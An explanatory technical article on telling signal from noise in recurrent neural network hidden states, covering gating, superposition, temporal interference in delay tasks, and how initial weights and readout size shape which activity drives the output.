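# Telling Meaningful Structure from Noise in the Hidden States of Recurrent Neural Networks

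## What a hidden state is and what "noise" in it can mean

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates at every step. People who print this vector while the network runs usually find a few numbers that follow something they can name, such as whether a quotation is open, and many more that follow nothing they recognise. "Noise" can mean several things when applied to these other numbers, and evidence that they are noise in one sense is not evidence that they are noise in another.

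### The update and the readout

Two functions define an RNN. The update makes the new hidden state out of the old one and the current input:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The readout, $y_t = g(h_t)$, turns the hidden state into the network's output. The state usually starts as all zeros.

A network that predicts the next word of a text might have 650 numbers in its hidden state and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For each word it reads, it looks up a learned vector $x_t$, and $f$ combines that vector with the previous 650 numbers to give 650 new ones. The readout multiplies these by a table of weights to give one score for each word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good predictor gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The word "keys" is now four steps back, and the network has no copy of it.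 The 650 numbers must therefore differ depending on whether the subject was singular or plural, because in a pure RNN earlier words can affect the output only through the hidden state.

Each of the 650 numbers is a unit. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.6 times unit 12 minus 0.8 times unit 301, and a single unit is the simplest case. The readout scores each word with a different weighted sum over all 650 units, so "are" and "is" correspond to different directions. Similarly, a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, can be represented along a direction without showing up clearly in any one unit.

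### What the gates do

The oldest form of the update is $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$, where $W$ and $U$ are tables of learned weights and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. It replaces every unit's value at every step. These networks are hard to train on long-range dependencies because the influence of an early input on a late error tends to shrink exponentially with the distance between them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) compared this plain design with two gated designs, the LSTM and the GRU. The gated networks clearly performed better on raw speech. A GRU performed best on three of the four music datasets, by small margins.

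The GRU is the simpler of the two gated designs. Without the constant offsets that most versions add, its equations are:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate $\tilde h_t$ is what the network could write at this step. For each unit, the update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the candidate to mix with how much of the old value. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares it to a mixing valve for hot and cold water. For example, if a unit's old value is 0.8, its candidate is −0.5 and its gate is 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67. The reset gate $r_t$ acts earlier. Where it is near 0, the network computes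 the candidate as if the old state were zero.

Differences in gate values compound quickly. A unit whose update gate stays at 0.01 keeps about 90% of its original content after ten steps, while one whose gate stays at 0.5 keeps about 0.1%. Neighbouring units can therefore change at very different rates. A unit that barely changes over fifty words may be storing something or may be idle, and you can't tell which just by looking at its values.

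An LSTM keeps two vectors. The first, the cell state, is the long-term store. A forget gate scales down its old content, and an input gate scales the new content that the network adds. An output gate controls how much of the cell state appears in the second vector, which the readout uses. Here, "hidden state" refers to both vectors. While the output gate is nearly shut, a value can stay in the cell state for a hundred steps with almost no effect on the predictions, then affect them strongly when the gate opens. A researcher who tested only the next prediction during those steps would mistake that unit for noise.

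State-space models, a more recent family of RNNs that includes Mamba, drop the squashing function from the memory update. The new state is the old state multiplied by a decay factor, plus a contribution from the current input, and the output is a weighted sum of the state's entries. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-2 computes a new decay factor from each token (a word or piece of a word). At a steady 0.99, a stored value halves in about 69 steps; at 0.9, in fewer than seven. Because the update is linear in the previous state, the whole state is a sum of faded contributions from past inputs, and one can calculate each input's share exactly. This makes the state easier to trace back to its inputs than a GRU's, but it doesn't show what the contributions mean.

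Another linear design makes directions part of the update itself. In the delta-rule models that Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, analyse, each step first removes some or all of what the state holds along one direction, which depends on the current input, and then adds new content. The erased direction need not line up with any single unit. (The state of these models is a table of numbers rather than one column, which changes nothing in what follows.)

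### Why the vector is hard to read

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, call what an LSTM learns a "dense black-box hidden representation". "Dense" means that most units are active at most steps. Tanh outputs exactly 0 only when its input is exactly 0, and ordinary training doesn't push units toward 0. Activity is therefore very weak evidence that a unit does anything.

The network is a "black box" because training only adjusts the weights to improve predictions, without assigning a role to each unit. If unit 12 comes to track plurals, that is a by-product, and the network would predict just as well with that information spread over forty units.

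The numbering of the units is arbitrary. Swapping units 12 and 301 in a trained GRU, along with the matching rows and columns in all the weight matrices, leaves every prediction unchanged. With 650 units, the number of such reorderings has more than 1,500 digits. Flipping the sign of a unit and the signs of the matching weights also has no effect on the predictions. So unit 12 in one training run has no particular connection to unit 12 in the next. Strobelt and colleagues gave up an early heatmap display partly because it drew attention to neighbouring rows that had no special relation.

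Mamba-2 allows even more freedom because all the units in a block share one decay factor. Rotating the state by any angle leaves the output unchanged if the vectors that write to it and read from it are rotated in the same way. A single unit is then one of infinitely many possible axes, and there is no more reason to think it meaningful than any other.

### Four things that people call noise

The 2016 paper on LSTMVis, a tool for looking at hidden states, summed up what researchers had seen in them so far as "some interpretable patterns but also significant noise". That description still fits, but it doesn't specify what the noise is. The same paper also uses "visual noise" to mean the clutter of a plot with more than 500 lines.

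A trained RNN's weights are fixed, so if it reads the same text twice, it goes through the same hidden states, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. The everyday meaning of "noise" as randomness therefore mostly doesn't apply to hidden states. Even when a unit's value jitters from word to word, the text determines the jitter. A language model often picks its next word at random from the probabilities it computes, but this happens after the readout, and the choice affects the hidden state only as the next input.

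The word covers at least four different things, each with an invented example here:

- Unused activity makes no difference to any output, at this step or later. Example: unit 40 jumps at every word with a "q" in it, and the predictions come out the same with the unit held at zero.
- Run-specific activity differs from one training run to the next, although the design and the data are the same. Example: in one network a direction drifts downward through every sentence, and in four retrained copies no direction does.
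- Chance matches come from the analyst's search. Example: unit 77 rises at every river name in the thirty sentences a student checked, and at none in the next three thousand.
- Injected noise consists of random numbers that somebody adds on purpose. Example: a laboratory shakes every unit a little at each training step, so that the finished network will tolerate disturbances.

Only injected noise is literally random. It is also the easiest kind to deal with, because whoever added it knows how large it is and can switch it off. Injecting noise was a routine part of training in the 2010s. Chung and colleagues, for example, added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.075 to the weights of all their networks, which indirectly disturbs the hidden state too.

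The other kinds of noise cause more confusion because they can overlap with each other and even with signal, which is activity that the network uses, now or at a later step, to produce its output. For example, two runs might store the plural along quite different directions. Each direction is specific to its run, but both are signal. Activity can also be common to all runs but unused. Five networks might all encode the length of every word because the word vectors happen to reveal it, even though none of them uses it. So we can't learn what a network uses by comparing runs, or what another run would have learned by testing what this one uses.

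Chance matches are another kind of noise, produced by the search rather than the network. Checking 650 units against 100 grammatical labels takes 65,000 comparisons. With a test that gives a false alarm once in a thousand tries, about 65 pairs will pass even if no unit tracks any of the labels. Unit 77 may match rivers only by chance and still be useful to the network in some other way.

### Unexplained activity

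Much of what people call noise is activity that they cannot explain with their method, and it fits none of these four. "Unexplained" is a safer word for it, because the problem may be with the method.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Networks with only 48 and 64 units repeated the whole sequence correctly 95% and 97% of the time. The final hidden state is the only link between reading and repeating, so it had to contain the symbols. The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions. To test this, they copied the supposed contents of some positions from one sequence's hidden state into another's and checked whether the repeated sequence changed to match. It always did with 1,024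 units and never did with 48 or 64. In these smaller networks, a variant of the test that looked for pairs of neighbouring symbols succeeded about 1% of the time.

The small networks did have readable structure, although the search for directions had missed it. The search method can work on networks this small, since it found such directions in control networks of the same size that did a similar copying task without feeding their own outputs back in. In the small networks that did feed their outputs back in, the update gates closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Scale therefore encoded position, and a direction can't separate the positions because it includes every scale. Swapping symbols by adding the right difference at the right scale produced the expected output 83% of the time in networks with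 48 units and 87% of the time in networks with 64.

That is strong evidence for a code that nobody had been looking for, although the remaining failures mean the account is incomplete. The task is small and artificial, and the larger networks did use separate directions, so the case doesn't show that such codes are common. It does show that a method can find no signal in a state that contains a lot of it.

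### Recurrent networks in current language models

For some years the study of RNN hidden states was slightly old-fashioned, because most language models were transformers. A transformer keeps an entry for every past token and looks back over the entries through a mechanism called attention, so its memory grows with the text. An RNN's memory stays the same size, which has brought recurrent designs back into use. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) noted that Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design, had matched or beaten transformers of equal size. They also found that most of the transformer analysis methods they tried worked on recurrent models.

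The largest recent case is K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (learned weights) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in its Kimi line in July 2026. It is built around Kimi Delta Attention, a delta-rule recurrent design despite its name. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of a 48-billion-parameter model from the year before. K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight Kimi model, is K3 with further training. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the same recurrent layers at a smaller scale.

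Researchers can also study small models of this type. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five language models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, in which 80% of the layers are recurrent. The release includes the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, so a well-equipped university group could train it several times and see what changes between runs.

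All of these are hybrids, with some layers of full attention among the recurrent ones, so recall is weaker evidence of what the recurrent state held than it is in a pure RNN. If a small GRU repeats nine symbols, they must have been in its hidden state, but when a hybrid recalls a name from ten pages back, the name may have come through an attention layer and never been in the recurrent state.

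## How one small memory holds many features at once

A recurrent network often has more features to remember than it has units. A hidden state of 650 units has room for only 650 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold more than 650 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. As a result, each unit responds to several unrelated features, and its activity looks like noise to anyone who expects one meaning per unit.

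### Overlapping directions

The smallest case is two features in one unit. Suppose feature A raises the unit by its value and feature B lowers it by its value. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, recovers A from the unit's value and B from the same value with its sign flipped. This fails when both features are active. If both equal 0.5, for example, the unit stays at 0. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, which means that each feature is zero most of the time. Two independent features that are each active in 1% of cases are both active in only 1 of 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that the share of variation a ReLU readout fails to recover shrinks towards zero as the two features get sparser, while every linear readout fails to recover at least half.

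In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small non-recurrent networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the networks kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. If one corner of the pentagon points along unit 1, that unit's responses to the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so an analyst who lists the inputs that raise the unit's activation would find three unrelated features.

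The overlaps between features can be much smaller in larger hidden states, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units.

A unit that mixes features is weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of features that don't overlap can make every unit mix them. They therefore define superposition as features having overlapping directions while a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Researchers can check both conditions in small networks with known features, but they usually don't know the features in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls superposition in those models a hypothesis.

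### Age as part of the feature

An RNN has to hold its inputs for a while, which adds to the crowding. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, start from an RNN with no squashing function:

$$h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$$

As in Mamba, the state is then a sum of contributions from past inputs. Substituting for the old state repeatedly, back to the start, gives

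$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W_h^s W_x x_{t-s}$$

The age $s$ of an input is the number of steps since it arrived, and $W_h^s$ means applying the recurrent weights $s$ times. If the input is a single number, the input weights $W_x$ form a single direction, $w_0$, and an input of age $s$ lies along $w_s = W_h^s w_0$. The direction of the same input therefore changes at each step. A network that must tell these ages apart in effect stores a separate feature for each one. Sharma and colleagues call this temporal superposition when the features outnumber the units.

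The experiments used the k-delay task to control how many ages a network needs, where an input's age is the number of steps since it arrived. The network reads a stream of numbers and must output each one exactly $k$ steps after it arrived, with 0 as the correct output for the first $k$ steps. At delay 3 it needs the inputs of ages 0, 1, 2 and 3, because it must output the age-3 input now and the younger ones later. It no longer needs anything older. With ten separate streams, the network needs 40 combinations of stream and age.

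An old result for linear networks with dense inputs is that a state of $N$ units has room for only about $N$ such items. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* calculated that memory capacity scales with network size. *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property* (2013) then proved that with sparse inputs it can grow faster than the number of units. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a related bound: small changes to past inputs can move a state of $d$ units in at most $d$ independent directions. In networks with 200 units, the effective number of directions was often far below 200. Superposition doesn't break this bound, because the extra features share directions, which works when they are rarely active together.

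### Delay 3 with two units

For example, a recurrent network might have two hidden units and, at each step, rotate its state by 90 degrees and shrink it to 0.9 of its length. An input of 1 enters the state as (1, 0), and the network must output it three steps after it arrives. By then it has become (0, −0.73), so the readout gives unit 1 a weight of 0 and unit 2 a weight of −1.37. The table shows the input's position in the state at each step.

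| Age | State (unit 1, unit 2) | Output, linear readout | Output, ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 0.90) | −1.23 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.81, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, −0.73) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.66, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.53, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | (0, −0.48) | 0.66 | 0.66 |

At ages 0, 1 and 2 the input has no positive projection on the readout, so a ReLU readout outputs zero until the input is due at age 3. Four more turns of 90 degrees make a full circle, so at age 7 the input lines up with the readout again, at $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, of the strength it had at age 3, and the network wrongly repeats the number.

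Sharma and colleagues call this projection interference. The readout picks up an input of the wrong age because that age's direction isn't at right angles to the readout. The −1.23 at age 1 is the same problem in a linear readout.

Composition interference requires at least two inputs. Suppose an input of 1 arrives now and another arrived two steps ago. Together they produce the state (0.19, 0), exactly the state that a single input of 0.29 from four steps ago would have produced, so no readout of this state can distinguish the two histories. The network's ReLU readout will give 0 when the older input is due to be output and 0.19 when the newer one is, but both outputs should be 1.

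### The four terms of the loss

Sharma and colleagues worked out how much each kind of interference adds to the error of a linear network in training. They assumed that the inputs are independent of each other and that each is non-zero with probability $p$. Write $\mu$ for the mean of the non-zero values, $\nu$ for the mean of their squares, and $a_s$ for the output that an input of 1 causes at age $s$. From step $k+1$ onwards, the expected squared error at each step is

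$$p\nu(a_k-1)^2 + p\nu\sum_{s\neq k}a_s^2 + p^2\mu^2\sum_{s\neq s'}a_s a_{s'} - 2p^2\mu^2\sum_{s\neq k}a_s$$

The task term, $p\nu(a_k-1)^2$, is zero when the input that is due comes out at full strength. The projection term adds up the squared outputs of all the wrong ages, so it can only raise the loss. The composition term multiplies the outputs of different ages in pairs. It is positive when two ages push the output the same way and negative when they cancel, so it favours directions that point away from each other. The mean correction arises because this network's readout has no constant offset, so if the inputs average more than zero, some leakage from wrong ages helps supply that average. This term vanishes if the readout has an offset or the inputs average zero.

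The composition and mean terms shrink with $p^2$, and the others only with $p$. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in most of the paper's experiments, the factor on the $p^2$ terms is 0.25 and the factor on the others is 0.33 when every input is non-zero. When one input in a hundred is non-zero, these factors fall to 0.000025 and 0.0033. So with sparse inputs, projection interference causes nearly all of the difficulty.

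The two-unit example does worse on this measure than a network that always outputs 0. Its errors at the wrong ages add up to 3.4 in units of $p\nu$, while the always-0 network scores 1. A ReLU readout reduces the 3.4 to 0.76, and all of the remaining error comes from age 7 and later returns.

### What trained networks do

Linear networks don't learn the 90-degree turn. In one run on the 3-delay task, training first aligned the directions for inputs of every age with the readout, then separated them in order of age. By training step 17,500, the recurrent weights rotated the state by about 29 degrees and shrank it to 0.77 of its length at each time step, so old inputs spiraled into the origin. Sharma and colleagues call this gradual fading smooth forgetting. They proved that unless the recurrence shrinks the state, error grows without limit on long sequences, except for weights balanced so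 exactly that training would never reach them.

With a ReLU readout, every direction on the side of the plane facing away from the readout produces an output of 0, so an input can be held there without causing interference. Sharma and colleagues call this half of the plane the interference-free space. They trained networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU readout (they call them state-space models, though these are far simpler than Mamba) on a delay of 7, at 200 levels of sparsity, with 1,000 networks at each level. Among the best 50 networks at each level, the total angle an input turned before it was due jumped from about 90 degrees to about 270 as inputs became sparse. The 270-degree path takes the input through the interference-free space before it reaches the readout.

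Sharma and colleagues speculate that networks don't use the free half when inputs are dense because the inputs would interfere with each other there. In the example, an input of age 1 contributes −1.23 in that half, enough to drown out an input of age 3 that is due at the same moment. With dense inputs, such collisions happen all the time.

Their best delay-3 networks closely match the example's rotation. When at least 70% of inputs were zero, these networks turned each input 269 to 270 degrees by the time it was due, or about 90 degrees per step. They also shrank it much faster, multiplying its size by 0.43 to 0.56 at each step instead of 0.9. At 0.45, the unwanted return at age 7 has 4% of the input's strength at age 3, instead of 66%. Results for other delays were less tidy. The best delay-5 network at 70% zeros turned its inputs by 797 degrees, more than two full circles.

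Networks that also apply a ReLU to the old state inside the update can do even better. After reading out an input, they can send it to the region where both units are negative, and the ReLU deletes it at the next step. This sharp forgetting prevents the input from returning at age 7.

### Which features get a place

When a network has several input streams, storing more features leaves less room to store each one for longer. Sharma and colleagues gave two-unit networks five features, each differing in importance from the next by only 3%. At delay 0 the best network kept all five, arranged in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues had found. It kept three at delay 1, two at delay 2, and one at delay 3 and above. The network either holds a feature for the full delay or drops it, because only the step where the feature is due counts, so holding it for two steps out of three doesn't help.

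The geometry carries over to somewhat larger networks. With ten features and a delay of 2, ten units held all 30 combinations of feature and age with almost no interference. Five units held many of the features with some interference, and two units held two features. The researchers also trained 1,000 networks of 100 units on 75 features at the same delay. In all of them, features at the wrong ages fell, on average, on the side of the readouts where the ReLU outputs 0. Some of these networks never learned to output features at the right age, probably because a ReLU stuck at 0 passes no training signal back. A leaky ReLU, which still passes back a small signal, fixed this.

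### What an analyst sees

In the two-unit example, unit 2 holds 0.9 times the previous input, minus 0.73 times the input from three steps ago, plus 0.59 times the input from five steps ago, and so on. On a dense input stream, this sum looks like jitter. The terms from one and three steps ago are useful, but the older terms are residue, and the network would work better without them.

The information needed for the current output can make up a very small share of a hidden unit's variance. Trained networks come close to a shrinkage factor of 0.45. At that value, with independent inputs, the number due for output accounts for only 4% of unit 2's variance. About 96% comes from the previous input, which has the wrong sign for the readout and produces no output. A researcher who dismissed the small variations as noise would therefore discard the number due for output.

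Unit 1 has a readout weight of 0, so setting the unit's activity to zero at one step doesn't change that step's output. But the 90-degree turn moves the contents of unit 1 into unit 2 at the next step, so the next output is 0 whatever the network has read. Unit 1 looks unused if judged only by its immediate effect, even though every input passes through it.

*Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes RNNs trained to report the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. The units changed their preferred orientation over time. Judging by its connections, the network probably caused this by moving the memory of the first line into a different set of directions while it took in the second. Someone who compared a unit's preference a few steps apart would have called it unstable.

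The mixing can sometimes be undone. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) presents an algorithm that builds new axes for the hidden state from the variables the network stores, revealing variables that overlap in the original units. Sparse autoencoders are designed to do this when the variables aren't known in advance.

### How far this carries

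Most of these results come from two-unit networks that only repeat their inputs, and the published pictures show the best of many runs. Sharma and colleagues checked 1,000 networks per setting and found the expected geometry in 8% to 54% of them. These percentages are rough because the test for ReLU-readout networks required a shrinkage factor above 0.5, which would have excluded even the best delay-3 networks at 90% zeros or more, whose factors were 0.43 to 0.47. Still, many training runs don't produce the expected geometry, so an analyst with a single trained network can't assume it has that geometry.

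The account also assumes that features are directions, which is not true of the small GRUs that stored position as scale. When Sharma and colleagues made the delay random, many networks also represented different ages along one shrinking line, with size partly encoding age. The researchers consider these results preliminary.

The assumption that inputs are independent is perhaps the least realistic, since neighbouring words and measurements usually resemble each other. When features are correlated, the overlap between them can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used networks without recurrence to compress lists of which words occur in a passage. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Filtering out this overlap would lose information.

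In *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026) solved the training of linear RNNs exactly for inputs correlated over time. In their simplest network, $b$ is the fraction of the old state kept at each step. In their task, the target's correlation with each input is multiplied by 0.6 for each step further back. With independent inputs, training settled at $b = 0.6$. When neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.3, it settled at 0.41, and at a correlation of 0.6 the network kept no memory at all. The current input already resembles the previous one, so it provides some of the information that memory would have, and retaining the past carries a larger penalty. Training builds positive memory only if the target's correlation with the previous input, divided by its correlation with the current one, exceeds the correlation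 between the two inputs.

At a correlation of 0.9, $b$ became −0.5. The state then holds the current input minus half of the previous one, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on, so it detects changes in the input. After an isolated input, the state flips sign at every step, which would be easy to dismiss as noise on a plot.

Fokam and colleagues also gave the network a second hidden dimension. In all 100 runs, one direction settled at $b = 0.6$ and stored information about past inputs, while the other settled at 0 and passed the current input straight to the output. A search for traces of earlier inputs would find nothing in the second direction, but the network needs it to reach the lowest error the task allows.

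## Why much of the activity does not drive the output

Suppose a network with 256 units outputs a single number. Its readout responds to only one direction of the hidden state. Activity along the 255 directions at right angles to it can affect the output only by changing later states, and some of it never does. How much activity lies in those directions and whether it looks the same in two training runs depend partly on factors that have little to do with the task, such as the initial random weights and the size of the readout weights.

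### What training keeps of the random start

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks of 256 units on three small tasks from neuroscience. The networks had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of two channels, or judge whichever of two noisy signals a cue pointed to, or compare two pulses separated by a delay. The researchers then split the recurrent weights of each trained network into the random matrix it started with and the change that training had made:

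$$W = W_0 + \Delta W$$

Training did not limit the form of $\Delta W$, a matrix of 65,536 numbers, but $\Delta W$ still had low rank, meaning that a few pieces add up to nearly all of it. Each piece is a rank-1 matrix, which measures the state along one direction and writes the result along another. The researchers ran the networks again with all of $W_0$ but only the strongest pieces of $\Delta W$. Between 2 and 10 pieces were enough to bring the error below 5% of its value before training.

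A linear network with one input and one output shows where the pieces come from. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. If the recurrent weights start at zero, the first change is a single piece that responds to the state's component along the input weights and pushes the state along the readout weights, which connects the input to the output. Other pieces grow more slowly, and the error is nearly gone before they matter. If the recurrent weights start out random, the piece forms from input and readout weights that the random matrix has transformed, so it is specific to that matrix.

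After training, the weights are still mostly the random numbers that the network began with. In both the larger networks of the 2010s and these small ones, researchers usually draw the starting weights $W_0$ with a standard deviation of $g/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of units and $g$ sets the strength. The norm of $W_0$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is then about $g\sqrt{N}$, or 14 for 256 units at $g = 0.9$. The norm of the change from training, $\Delta W$, doesn't grow with the size of the network, and it shrinks as $g$ rises.

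A small change to such a matrix can still strongly affect the network's activity, as *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* (Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2019) explains. Each eigenvalue of the recurrent weights is the factor by which they multiply one pattern of activity. A pattern can sustain itself if its factor is above 1 and fades if its factor is below 1. At $g = 0.8$, no factor of a large random matrix exceeds 0.8 in size, so all activity fades without input. Adding a rank-1 matrix can move a single factor out to 1.5, say, and leave the rest spread as before. In a network of 1,000 units, the smallest rank-1 matrix that does this has a norm of about 1.3, compared with 25 for the random weights.

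The network can then settle into a steady state with two parts. The first is the pattern that the added piece sustains, and the second is the activity that results when the random weights scatter this pattern across the units. At $g = 0.8$, if the units' values have a variance of 1, the scattered part accounts for about a quarter of that variance. A copy of the network with a different random matrix would scatter the pattern differently.

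This activity is run-specific, but the network may well use it. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of $W_0$ and left $\Delta W$ alone, performance dropped sharply on all three tasks unless the starting weights were very weak. Training had fitted the learned pieces to one particular random matrix. (Shuffling disturbs the whole matrix at once, so it can't show how much any one part of it matters.)

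The same holds for a larger network. The researchers trained a two-layer LSTM to judge whether film reviews were positive. When they left the random weights intact and kept only ten pieces of the learned change, the network reached full accuracy. When they kept only the strongest pieces of the trained matrices themselves, they needed more than half of the 256. The weak pieces seemed unimportant, but removing them made the network worse.

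Weak pieces of the recurrent weights can also have an identifiable function. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained RNN agents to stop at a reward zone on a track. The zone was often unmarked, so the agent had to work out its position from its own speed. Five pieces of the recurrent weights were enough to earn more than 75% of the rewards, but going above 99% took at least 224. When the speed changed suddenly, the position estimate was wrong for one step, and the weaker pieces corrected it at the next. They decomposed the trained weights as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much of this correction came from learning and how much from the random initial weights.

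### The size of the readout weights

The readout weights affect where the output sits in the hidden state. At any step the output is a weighted sum of the units, $y = w_{\text{out}} \cdot h$. The correlation between the weights and the state is

$$\rho = \frac{w_{\text{out}} \cdot h}{\|w_{\text{out}}\|\,\|h\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rearranging gives

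$$y = \rho\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|\,\|h\|$$

The task fixes $y$. If the readout weights are longer, then either the state must be shorter or the correlation must be lower.

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024, *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*) trained networks of 512 units on five tasks. The readout weights started either large (a length of about 1) or small (about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044). If a typical unit has a value around 1, the state has a length of about 23. To produce an output of 1, the state must then have a correlation of about 1 with the small weights but only 0.044 with the large ones, which is an angle of 87 degrees. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are typically about that close to perpendicular.

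To see which activity produces the output, split the state into its leading principal components (the directions along which it varies most) and everything else:

$$y = \|w_{\text{out}}\|\left(\rho_{\text{lead}}\|h_{\text{lead}}\| + \rho_{\text{trail}}\|h_{\text{trail}}\|\right)$$

Suppose the leading part of the activity has length 22 and the trailing part has length 1. With large readout weights, the trailing part can produce an output of 1 by itself if it lines up with them, and the leading part has to stay nearly perpendicular to them or the output will be far too big. Schuessler and colleagues call this regime oblique. With small weights, the trailing part can contribute at most 0.044, so the output has to come from the leading part, and the regime is called aligned.

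Training increased the small readout weights somewhat, but they stayed smaller than weights that started large, so the initial size largely determined the regime. Standard software starts with large weights, while the networks in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* start with small ones. Two laboratories could therefore train the same network design on the same task and reach different conclusions about whether the main activity resembles the output.

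All of this concerns networks with one to three outputs. A language model that scores 10,000 words from 650 units generally has some readout weight on every direction of its hidden state, so less of its activity can leave the output unchanged. Many directions may still have only tiny effects.

### The cycling task

The clearest example is a task modelled on monkeys turning a hand pedal. The network's two outputs must trace a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a pulse at the start. Schuessler and colleagues trained one network with small readout weights and another with large ones, then tried to reconstruct each network's outputs from the principal components of its activity.

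| | Aligned network | Oblique network |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of the output rebuilt from two components | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Components needed for $R^2$ above 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| Components that hold 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |

$R^2$ is the share of the output's variation that the reconstruction reproduces. The two networks look much alike by variance alone. But keeping only the five components that hold 90% of the oblique network's variance, and treating the rest as noise, would discard part of what the readout uses. In that network's two largest components, the state turned the same way for both pulses, while the outputs turned in opposite directions. The state's opposite turning appeared in components with little variance.

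Variance can be a similarly poor guide to a component's importance in other tasks. In one of Hawes and Nolan's agents, the sixth component accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%.

The oblique network also uses its large components. Schuessler and colleagues pushed the state once, midway through a trial, and let the network run on. A push along the readout weights made the oblique network's output jump to about 80, although the target never exceeds 1, and then the output returned to its original wave. A push of the same size along the first principal component left the wave permanently out of phase. In the aligned network, pushes in either direction did lasting damage. The oblique network's large components carry the feedback that keeps the rhythm going, so they affect all later output while contributing almost nothing to the current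 output. Inputs held in the interference-free space of a ReLU network are similar in this respect.

### Why the state doesn't just shrink

A network with large readout weights could, in principle, keep its output in range by making its whole state small. Schuessler and colleagues found that this happens when training includes no noise. They trained such networks to produce a sine wave. Training that started from weak random weights found a tiny rotation that produced the wave, but random disturbances added afterwards destroyed the rotation. A state this small barely engages the squashing function, and its feedback is only just strong enough to sustain it.

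Networks that started with stronger random weights were chaotic before training and remained so. Training added a small correction that made the output pass through the 20 target points, and the wave broke down after the last one. Nearly all the activity in such a network is left over from initialisation, which probably makes it the purest example of run-specific activity in these experiments. The output still depends on this activity, because the correction only works on top of that particular activity.

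Both solutions disappeared when the researchers injected noise at every step of training, and the networks became oblique instead. With large readout weights, a random disturbance of 0.2 in each unit becomes one of about 0.2 in the output, compared with less than 0.01 with small weights. So the state has to grow until the noise can't disrupt it, and as it grows it has to turn away from the readout weights. Training also builds a negative feedback loop that damps fluctuations along the readout direction. In oblique networks, the state fluctuated less along that direction than along a random one on all five tasks, while in aligned networks it fluctuated more.

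The damping develops slowly during training. In a linear version of the problem, the network learned the right average output first, and the error due to noise then fell only with the cube root of training time. A network whose training stops early may therefore not have reached its final regime.

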